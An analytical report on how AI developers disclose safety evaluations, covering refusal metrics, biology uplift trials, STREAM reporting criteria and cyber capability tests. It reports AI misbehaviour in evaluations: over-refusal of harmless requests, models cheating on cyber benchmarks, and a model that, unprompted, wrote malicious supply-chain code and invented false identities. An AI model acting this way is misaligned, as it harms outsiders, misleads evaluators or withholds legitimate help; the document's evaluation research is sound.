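Traditional refusal training teaches a model to judge a request and answer or decline it. This works badly for "dual-use" requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Someone who asks how a toxin affects the body might be a nurse or a poisoner, and the wording may not reveal which.

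*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper, describes a way to train a model by judging its answers instead of the user's apparent intent. The model first learns to reason about OpenAI's written policies. Reinforcement learning then reduces the reward for unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards direct or indirect help. For example, the model could explain a toxin's symptoms and treatment but leave out how to produce it.

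Suppose 100 people ask dual-use questions. An older model refuses 60 and answers 40 in full, and 10 of those answers contain dangerous details. A newer model refuses 10 and answers the other 90 fully or partly, and 3 of those answers contain dangerous details. The refusal rate falls from 60% to 10%, but the number of dangerous answers also falls, from 10 to 3. OpenAI found a similar improvement in real models. GPT-5, which it trained with the new method, was safer on dual-use requests and more helpful than the older o3, and GPT-5's remaining failures were less severe. The two models differ in other ways, but OpenAI also found benefits from the method in controlled experiments.

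A developer can also improve a model's answers in ways that a refusal rate does not measure. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a method that adds explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals without changing what the model refuses.

OpenAI and Anthropic now use broader measures than the refusal rate. OpenAI reports a "safe completion rate", the share of responses that its policies don't prohibit. Anthropic reports a "harmless response rate", the share that don't facilitate the requested harm. These are better measures of safety, but they depend more on the grader, because it may take a chemist to tell whether a partial answer gives too much away, whereas almost anyone can recognise a flat refusal. Reports should therefore explain what counts as unsafe, how many failures there were and how severe they were.

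### What recent system cards report

Here are some of the figures Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026. The two companies used different requests and graders, so the figures can only be compared within each company.

| Model and setting | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, no added instructions | 94.67% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, no added instructions | 96.34% | 0.09% |
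| Claude Fable 5.1, on claude.ai | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5, on claude.ai | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, biology | 94.3% of severe requests | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, biology | 99.8% of severe requests | 2.2% |

In Anthropic's figures, whether Fable 5.1 fails more often than Opus 5 depends on how people use the models. Fable 5.1 fails more often when businesses build on the models through Anthropic's programming interface, which starts without a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). On claude.ai, where Anthropic supplies those instructions, Fable 5.1 fails about a third as often as Opus 5. A report that covered only one setting would mislead people who use the other about which model is safer.

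In its summary of Astra's safety, OpenAI claims that the model handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. The biology figures support only the first claim. Astra refused harmless biology requests at twice the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, although the table gives no error margins, so some of the difference may be chance. The summary's claim draws on other tests, so the biology result doesn't refute it, but a biologist would want to know about the exception. The equivalent table for cybersecurity has no figures for harmless requests. In that table, Astra handled 97.0% of a set of real chats safely, compared with 98.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

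Models refuse less reliably when they work as agents, taking actions instead of only answering questions. In the coding test with 61 harmful requests, Anthropic found that Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3%, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5. Haiku 5.5 also helped with 98.9% of permitted security requests, up from 88.7%. Reporting both rates is good practice because it shows that the newer model didn't improve by refusing everything.

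Outside tests can find much higher rates of over-refusal than developers' own tests. *AOR-Bench* found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview refused about 56% of harmless audio requests that seemed harmful. The researchers chose these requests to provoke mistakes, so the result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0%. But it suggests that a low rate for text may be a poor guide to the rate for other kinds of input.

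### What shared benchmarks measure

Developers' own tests can't show which company's model is safer. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is one attempt at a common test. It covers 12 hazard categories, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says each language has 12,000 public requests for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. Keeping the official requests private guards against contamination.

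Several AI models identify responses that violate a written standard. Each tested system then gets a grade from Poor to Excellent, based on its percentage of violations (MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*). The grades are generally relative to two reference systems, so a grade of "Good" partly depends on how safe those systems were. The test can cover either a bare model or a complete product with filters (OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*), so a developer that advertises its grade should specify which one it tested.

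AILuminate measures unsafe answers, and a refusal is only one way to avoid giving one. A system that refused every request would presumably earn an Excellent, so developers should report an over-refusal rate alongside the grade. The technical paper, *AILuminate*, acknowledges that the graders are uncertain and that testing single exchanges misses what happens in longer conversations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that several leading models earned Good or Very Good under normal conditions, but every model tested did worse when people tried to bypass its safeguards.

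The industry has not settled on one benchmark. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, uses HELM Safety, HELM AIR, TrustLLM and tests from the Center for AI Safety to judge how safely their models perform. A developer could report whichever public test it scores best on, which is a reason for developers to agree on at least one that they all report.

### Which topics belong in a refusal test?

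Even on weapons, there is broad agreement only about the clearest cases, such as refusing to help a stranger make a nerve agent. The harmless requests that Claude Opus 4.5 refused were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, which researchers and journalists have good reasons to ask about. OpenAI deals with this in its biology test by reporting results for severe, dual-use and harmless requests separately.

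Medical topics are harder because experts disagree about the right answer. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to give a dose for injecting an illegal drug but then described how to make an injection safer. Many public health workers would approve of that answer because it may help people who would inject anyway avoid an infection or an overdose. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and counted many answers of this kind as failures, even when they discouraged drug use. Illegal drugs account for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in the setting without added instructions, so the apparent decline in safety depends largely on a disputed question of drug policy.

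A model can fail by refusing a political request. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* found that many wrongly refused requests concerned persuasion, political disagreement or socially sensitive subjects. Meta's Llama-3-8B, for example, declined to create a website because it would feature "debatable content". But Anthropic tests whether models assist with covert influence campaigns, and it counts even partial help as harmful, including help with ordinary-looking tasks such as editing text. A request to polish a political post could be legitimate or part of such a campaign, depending on who is behind it.

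Refusals on contested topics are better reported separately from the headline rate, along with the rules the grader applied. Leaving these topics out of refusal tests would avoid scores that reflect the developer's own opinions, but it would also make it easier to miss a model that refused one political side more often than the other. These refusals also probably affect far more users than refusals about nerve agents do. Whether a government could require this reporting without regulating speech is a separate question.

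For politics, developers can also test whether a model treats opposing sides alike. Anthropic gives its models 1,350 pairs of requests for the same thing from opposite political perspectives, and a Claude model checks whether both answers are similar in depth and quality. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% without added instructions, compared with 86.2% for Sonnet 5. Someone still has to decide what makes a fair pair, and using one Claude model to grade another could hide a bias they share. But people who disagree about whether a model should write political arguments can still agree that it should write them for both sides or neither.

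## What should a report say about help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons?

When a model answers a question about weapons, the danger depends on how much the answer helps. A report should explain who might misuse the model, for what, and how much better they would do with it than without it. Developers rarely measure this uplift directly. Most of their evidence comes from testing the model on its own, so the report also has to explain why a test score is evidence about what a person could do with the model's help.

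### Four kinds of test

Developers' tests get slower and more expensive as they get closer to measuring real uplift.

*Knowledge benchmarks* are sets of questions with agreed answers, often multiple-choice. They cost little to run, and a developer can give the same questions to every model it builds. They are most useful when a model does badly. A model that fails an easy test of laboratory knowledge probably can't guide anyone through the laboratory work, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests. A high score is less informative because the answer options can reveal the correct answer, and because experts usually write the questions, using technical terms that a beginner wouldn't know to type.

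In *long-form tasks*, the model writes a whole procedure or plan, which is graded by experts or by another AI model using the experts' marking scheme. These tasks show whether a model can put its knowledge together without a list of options. But the grading is more subjective, and AI graders sometimes favour models from their own family. Even if an expert thinks a procedure would work, a novice might not be able to carry it out or notice a wrong step.

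*Agent tasks* give the model tools, such as databases and design software, and have it finish a job with many steps. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of one of Anthropic's findings on chemical and biological weapons, reports that the model designs RNA sequences in one task the company introduced in May 2026. A model that does this kind of work itself could replace a specialist, which is a different danger from explaining things to a beginner. But agent tasks cover only the work done on a computer.

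*Controlled trials* randomly assign some people to use the model and others to use only the tools they would otherwise have. They are the only tests that measure uplift directly. Most published studies with people have asked them to find information or write plans. Laboratory studies are rare, and until 2026 they were very short or had at most ten participants. Trials also take months, and their results apply only to the people, tasks and models in them.

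A developer has to decide which threat it is worried about before it can choose a test, because the most realistic test isn't always the most relevant. For example, a trial with novices provides little evidence about whether a model could replace a specialist on a well-funded team. Nor does a test of RNA design show much about whether a student could learn to grow cells.

### What a trial with 153 novices found

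The largest laboratory trial so far ran for eight weeks in summer 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. Participants had to work out their own methods and choose their own materials. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

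The researchers chose their main measure in advance. It was the number of people who completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal.

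So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). It met the standard when the researchers counted only people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but one significant result among several comparisons is weaker evidence than it would be if the researchers had made only that comparison. People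 with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the pooled evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the model is right) of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%. The upper limit of the interval is the same as the one for the core tasks, but it comes from a different calculation.

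A developer could describe this trial in many ways, and some of them would mislead:

| What a report might say | Do the data support it? |
|---|---|
| "We found no significant increase in the share of novices who completed the core tasks." | Yes, but the report should add that only nine people completed them. |
| "The models gave novices no help." | No. The data are compatible with a large reduction in success and with more than a doubling. |
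| "The models made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task." | Only as an estimate, with its interval and a note that the researchers made this analysis after the trial. The interval includes no effect. |
| "The models probably didn't multiply average success at a typical task by more than about 2.6." | Yes, for similar users, and if the statistical model is sound. |
| "Three tasks in a row would multiply success by 1.42 three times, or about 2.9." | No. The same statistical model estimates 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. |
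| "A novice with AI couldn't make a dangerous virus." | No. The trial measured average performance on separate, simplified tasks. A determined group might do better, or might fail at work that the trial left out, such as setting up a laboratory. |
| "Today's models give novices little uplift." | No. The newest models in the trial came out in August 2025. |

A report that gives a ratio should also give the starting rate, because that number most affects how many people could succeed. Multiplying the success rate by 1.42 would raise it from 6.6% to 9.4%, or from 50% to 71%.

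The models in the trial helped participants less than their strong scores on biology benchmarks might suggest. Benchmarks may exaggerate how useful a model is to people who can't spot its mistakes. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and the wrong reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells is easier than reading about it. Participants also may not have known how to use the models well. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, which suggests that more use alone wouldn't have helped, though more skilful use might have.

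If the second explanation is right, uplift could grow as people get used to AI, even if the models stay the same. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. No one seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

The trial is also a reason not to rely on participants' own judgments of how much AI helps. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to believe it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped. When most participants in Anthropic's later biology exercise said they had needed the model to finish in time, they too were guessing what would have happened under different conditions. They may have been right, but a comparison group would be needed to confirm it.

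### How STREAM grades a report

Developers will keep relying on benchmarks, because they can't run an eight-week trial for every release. STREAM sets out what a model report should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues revised it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report gets half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting all of it:

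| Group | Partial reporting | What full reporting adds |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The ability tested, the kind of attacker and weapon the developer has in mind, and a sample question, redacted if necessary | Why the test suits that threat, which scores would suggest danger or safety, and whether the developer set them before testing |
| Test construction and grading | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answers, and who or what graded the responses | Quality checks, how the developer recruited the graders or set up an AI grader, and a figure for how well graders agreed |
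| Elicitation | The model version, the safeguards left on, and the prompting methods and tools | Sample prompts, limits on time and computing, and how hard testers tried to get past any safeguards |
| Performance | A suitable summary score with an error margin, and whether the developer tested other conditions | The number of runs, and scores under the other conditions or a reason for not trying any |
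| Baselines | The number of people who took the test, their qualifications, scores, time and resources, or a reason for using another comparison | How the developer recruited and motivated them, error margins, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, how it affected the release, what evidence would have changed it, and whether there were notable disagreements | How much each test counted, whether the developer registered its criteria in advance, and when a model might reach the next threshold |

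Suppose a report says only that a model scored 47% on a biology test, "below expert level". Whether that is reassuring depends on the threat. If the developer is worried about the model replacing experts, a score below theirs is good news. If it is worried about the model helping novices, the score is less reassuring, because a model that knows less than experts could still know far more than a novice. The developer should therefore decide, before seeing the result, what score would change its mind. Otherwise it will be tempted to find a reason why 47% is fine, and later why 60% is fine too.

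The details of the test affect what 47% means. OpenAI, for example, changed a published benchmark called ProtocolQA from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The new version is probably a better test, but a reader who compared its score with published scores on the original would underestimate the model. A report should also explain how the grader treats an answer that is almost right, since one serious error can ruin an otherwise correct laboratory procedure.

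The way testers elicit a model's abilities can reverse the conclusion. In a made-up example by McCaslin and colleagues, experts average 62%, while a model averages 47.3% in the standard set-up and 63.7% with extra software, longer limits and the best of five answers. A developer could honestly describe this model as well below the experts or about level with them. The relevant figure depends on the attacker, because someone has to recognise the best of the five answers, which an expert might manage but a novice often couldn't. The report should give both figures and explain which kind of attacker each one represents.

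An average can also hide the most worrying answers. If a model gives a useless answer nine times and a dangerous one the tenth time, someone who can tell the difference can get the dangerous answer by asking repeatedly. STREAM leaves the choice of statistic to the developer but suggests that the average and the maximum will be the most informative in most cases.

A poor baseline can mislead in either direction. Experts who are rushed, badly paid or working outside their field will score too low and make the model look more dangerous than it is. Comparing a new model with an older one makes it look less dangerous than it is, a problem McCaslin and colleagues call "ratcheting". Each new model looks only slightly better than the last, so nobody notices how capable the models have become. If ten models in a row each do 5% better than the one before, the tenth will do 63% better than the model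 that preceded the first. A comparison with last year's model also can't show whether the state laws' exclusion for information available without AI applies.

The interpretation criteria are the most useful part of STREAM because they cover the step from measurement to risk assessment, where disclosures are usually weakest. They also call for developers to report how long staff had to consider the results before release. A developer that had two weeks to think about a surprising score deserves more trust than one that had two days, and the length of the review is easy to disclose.

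STREAM requires all this information to be in the model report itself. A developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the paper that introduced the benchmark. This makes reports longer, but someone trying to check a claim shouldn't have to collect the evidence from several places. If several tests use the same method, developers can describe it once.

STREAM rates only how well a developer reports its tests. A full account of a bad test can get full marks, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. The criteria also fit benchmarks better than trials with people. A report on a trial should state the main measure the developer chose in advance, the number of people in each group, how many dropped out and how large an effect the trial could have detected. Without that last figure, a developer could run a tiny trial, find no significant uplift and present this as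 good news.

### How Anthropic states its conclusions

Anthropic uses two categories for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain known weapons and use them. CB-2 concerns new weapons. MCNAIR describes the test as whether a model could replace the very specialised experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, Anthropic treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2.

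The CB-1 finding is partly a precaution. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave enough help with weapons to need stricter safeguards, so it applied them. Opus 4 was also one of the models available in the trial by Hong and colleagues, who found no significant increase in novices completing the core tasks. These results are compatible because the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the odds, and a company that can't rule out a serious danger has good reason to act as if it exists. But a reader who saw only "needs stricter safeguards" would get a very different idea of the model from one who saw only "no significant increase".

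The finding that Opus 5.5 is not CB-2 needs stronger evidence, because if it is wrong, a more dangerous model would have weaker protection. The card's executive summary gives two reasons for the finding. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 out of CB-2. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit how far the model can substitute for scarce human experts.

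This is a sensible argument, but the summary doesn't include enough information for a reader to challenge it. It contains no chemical or biological test scores, and it doesn't name the weaknesses or explain what result would have put the model in CB-2. To challenge the finding, a reader has to go through the detailed results and then look up why Mythos 5.1 fell short. They also need to know which version of the threshold applied, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among its recent policy changes. STREAM's single-document rule is meant to prevent an argument from being spread over several documents in this way.

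The comparison with Mythos 5.1 is also part of a series. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not CB-2, although it thought that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In July, it judged that Claude Opus 5 was not CB-2 either and posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 followed, and Opus 5.5 came three weeks later. Each comparison may be fair, but together they could let risk rise in small steps, especially when the first model in the series was already close to the CB-2 threshold.

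Anthropic ran new tests on Mythos 5.1, some with people, so the series doesn't depend on comparisons alone. However, the newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of was the RNA design task from May. A test can stop being informative as models improve, because two models may get similar scores when neither has much room to do better.

Anthropic's choice of safeguards doesn't follow from the labels either. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are both CB-1 and not CB-2, but Opus 5 has the same level of protection as the older Claude Opus 4.8, while Opus 5.5 has the expanded biological safeguards that Anthropic uses for its Fable models. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi had already noted that Opus 5 looked slightly better than Mythos 5 at virology and asked why Fable 5 needed stronger biology filters if Opus 5 didn't. Anthropic's explanation was that Opus 5 wastes effort checking its own work and often misjudges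 how much a task requires. It is hard to know how much these faults would slow down a patient attacker. A report should explain what evidence leads the company to strengthen its safeguards when the category stays the same.

Outside testing doesn't necessarily fill the gap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the outside groups that tested the model before release. METR (2026) looked at whether the model would greatly accelerate AI research and was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, so it isn't evidence for or against the CB-2 finding. Reports should list which outside groups tested for which danger, because readers could otherwise take "independently tested" to cover every danger.

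Some conclusions are vaguer than a category. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the uplift for people who otherwise couldn't develop these weapons as "limited", and added that it was uncertain. The company was right to admit the uncertainty, but "limited" could describe a 10% improvement or a doubling.

The Opus 5.5 finding would be more useful if Anthropic gave the model's scores next to those of Mythos 5.1 and the relevant experts, with error margins, and described the weaknesses in general terms, including how often they appeared. Anthropic could also state what result would have led it to choose CB-2, as thezvi wanted for Mythos 5.2. A biologist could then argue that the threshold was too high or that a good team could work around the weaknesses. None of this requires publishing a dangerous question or answer.

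### Radiological and nuclear weapons

The state laws cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but developers publish much less about the last two. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1 has a section called "CBRN evaluations", but all the results it lists are biological. The company's current CB categories leave out radiological and nuclear weapons even in name. STREAM doesn't cover them either, partly because there seems to be more agreement about what level of ability is dangerous in chemistry and biology than in many other areas.

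Secrecy law is probably one reason for the silence. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, and the government has long held that the restriction covers even designs that private citizens work out themselves. A company may therefore need government help even to write a realistic test or grade the answers, and may not be allowed to publish the results.

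Developers may also see less need for these tests. A nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely, so good advice alone is of limited use to an attacker. The argument is weaker for radiological weapons, because radioactive materials have many civilian uses.

When a report leaves these weapons out, a reader can't tell whether nobody tested for them, the tests found nothing worrying or the results are classified. A developer can clear this up without revealing anything dangerous by stating, for each of the four kinds of weapon, whether anyone tested the model, who did so and what the developer concluded. Where it can't publish the evidence, it could follow STREAM's approach to sensitive details by showing the evidence to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and including that body's statement in the report.

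## What should a report say about help with cyberattacks?

Cyber tests tend to give clearer results than weapons tests because a developer can set up a computer, tell the model to break in and see what happens, but can't safely check whether a model's recipe for a nerve agent works. The results of cyber tests depend heavily on the conditions, such as how long the model had and whether anyone was defending the computer, so a report has to describe those conditions.

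### How cyber tests differ from weapons tests

In many cyber tests, the testers hide a "flag", a secret piece of text, in the target system, and a program can check whether the model returns it. A model that returns the flag has usually got in, but the flag doesn't show how the model got it. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 known software flaws, OpenAI counts a success only if the model retrieves the flag and an AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw. This extra check matters because in July 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A report should explain how testers looked for cheating and how they scored any they found.

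Cyber tests also become too easy quickly. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete its expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. OpenAI has retired both benchmarks it used to assess whether models had reached its High level of cyber capability. When a developer replaces a test, it should also run its previous model on the new one, as OpenAI did for Astra, so readers can see how much has changed.

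The same skills serve attackers and defenders. Security teams look for flaws to fix them, and they often need a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious. OpenAI gives vetted defenders less restricted access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests that involved creating a proof-of-concept attack, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks without this access and 92% with it. Whether either figure is good or bad depends on who has the access. A report should give results for each level of access and state who can get it.

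Most cyber tests measure what a model can do alone rather than uplift. OpenAI points out that in most security research with AI agents, a person supplies ideas and steers the agent away from dead ends. A skilled attacker using the model might therefore do better than the model alone, while a novice might do no better. Measuring uplift would require a controlled trial like the one in biology.

### Isolated challenges

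The simplest cyber tests are "capture-the-flag" challenges, each of which tests a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. They are easy to repeat, and testers can compare a model's results with the time a human expert needs.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses these times to estimate the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length for the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted.

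It is hard to say how much better. Only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI couldn't find the model's limit. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. The cap keeps results comparable over time, but it understates what recent models can do. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

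### Simulated networks

A real attack on a company requires many steps across many machines. To test whether a model can carry one out, evaluators build a *cyber range*, a simulated network with planted weaknesses. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the network as having about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with no passwords and has to steal some, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database.

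In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a later version of the same model had finished it in 6 of 10.

The success rate appears to have doubled, but ten attempts are too few to be sure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a success rate, and it works well with few attempts. If *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of attempts, the 95% interval is

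(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

| Version of Mythos Preview | Finished | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 report | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| May 2026 report | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |

The intervals overlap a lot. If the two versions were equally good and finished nine times between them, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. Testers would need about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between completion rates of 30% and 60%.

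The newer version also finished AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version never finished it, which makes it more likely that the newer version was better. The number of steps completed is also useful because it distinguishes a model that fails at step 2 from one that fails at step 31. The earlier version averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. More attempts on the same range would reduce the uncertainty about that range but wouldn't show how the model would do on a different network.

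A report should also explain where a model got stuck. In Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, the earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Without that detail, readers might conclude that the model couldn't attack a factory.

The biggest limitation of AISI's ranges is that they have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The ranges also begin after the attacker has gained access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. A developer that quoted "6 of 10" without this qualification would make the model sound more dangerous than the evidence shows.

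### Finding unknown flaws

In vulnerability discovery tests, a model looks for flaws in real software. These tests are the most realistic because nobody has planted a weakness or prepared a route for the model to find. Flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about are called *zero-days*.

Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for cyber capabilities, ran Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. These overall rates don't show how much the results varied with difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for Sol, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest. Those seven failures aren't strong evidence that Astra can't solve challenges of that kind, because a model with a 35% chance of solving each one would still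 fail all seven about 5% of the time.

The scoring rules matter as much as the difficulty. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it could have failed many times along the way, because it had five attempts at each of 41 known flaws and needed only one complete success for full marks on each flaw. A model that succeeded in half of its attempts would succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time. This scoring is reasonable because attackers can usually try again, but a report should also give the success rate for a single attempt.

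OpenAI also gives an example of the contamination it was worried about. Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it was given, recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that instead. The benchmark counted this as a success. Recalling old flaws is useful to an attacker whose target hasn't installed updates, but it is weak evidence of an ability to find new ones.

### What a report should record

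A cyber result is hard to interpret without the following information. Each example shows how much the conditions can matter:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower, but the earlier one did not. |
| Number of attempts and how testers combined them | Astra solved 99.2% of a set of reverse-engineering problems when OpenAI counted the best of four attempts. |
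| Time and token budget | GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks every time under the token limit, and the sixth every time without it. |
| Tools | In OpenAI's browser test, Astra had the source code, debugging tools and up to 64 subagents, additional AI agents working on parts of the task. |
| Human help | Experts supervised that test for safety but could not give Astra ideas or direct its research. |
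| Defences present | Astra's first successful browser attack was on a version that lacked some of the protections in the public release. |
| Safeguards on or off | Daybreak Blue raised Astra's completion of proof-of-concept attacks from 2.4% to 92%. |
| Network access | OpenAI kept ExploitGym offline to reduce cheating and the risk of a model escaping the test. |

A report should state which version of the model was tested, because leaving this out has already caused confusion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some published benchmark results came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. People who thought the model was no better than GPT-5.5 could therefore have been describing the early version accurately, but not the one in use.

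None of this information would help an attacker much, and most of it fits in a few lines. Developers have little reason to leave it out, even when they can't name the software the model attacked.

### Safeguards on or off

In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether Astra would attack outsiders without being asked. Astra had to solve a difficult security challenge in a simulation where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In some attempts it tried a *supply-chain attack*, which is tampering with software the target depends on. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented false identities to get the code accepted. Other AI models simulated the internet, so nobody was harmed.

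AISI found that Astra attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In its summary of the test in Astra's system card, OpenAI doesn't say whether its cyber classifiers were on. Readers need to know this to judge how the public version would behave, because customers use Astra with them on. If the classifiers were off in the test, the public version might attack outsiders less often.

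Testers can have a good reason to switch the classifiers off. AISI did so in a different evaluation in July 2026 to find out what the models were capable of, and it pointed out that the public doesn't get the models in that form. As with refusal rates, a developer should report results both with the classifiers on and with them off where it can.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference in the supply-chain test. According to OpenAI's summary, Astra carried out malicious actions of this kind in 60 of 499 attempts (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the rate fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). Astra also often reasoned about whether the environment was simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much that affected Astra's behaviour.

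### How OpenAI placed Astra at Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to scaling up cyberattacks. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if it can by itself exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

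OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. On 1 September, it said it believed Astra met the Critical threshold. A developer could truthfully say that it cannot rule out Critical for a model it has barely tested, but the second claim requires evidence that the model has the ability. Developers should state in their reports which claim they are making.

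OpenAI's description of Astra's abilities closely follows the definition about unknown flaws. OpenAI's best evidence comes from tests in which experts gave Astra a goal and left it to work. Astra took 29 hours to build an attack on a browser that let it run commands outside the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke through the protections of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. That attack gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, so a real attacker would first have needed a way onto it.

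Irregular's tests covered more than these two products, and Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", and OpenAI doesn't explain how it weighed the two sets of results. It would help if OpenAI defined "hardened" and stated how many systems count as "many".

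This uncertainty would be more worrying if OpenAI had placed Astra below Critical. If the Critical rating is wrong, the company has applied stronger safeguards than its policy required.

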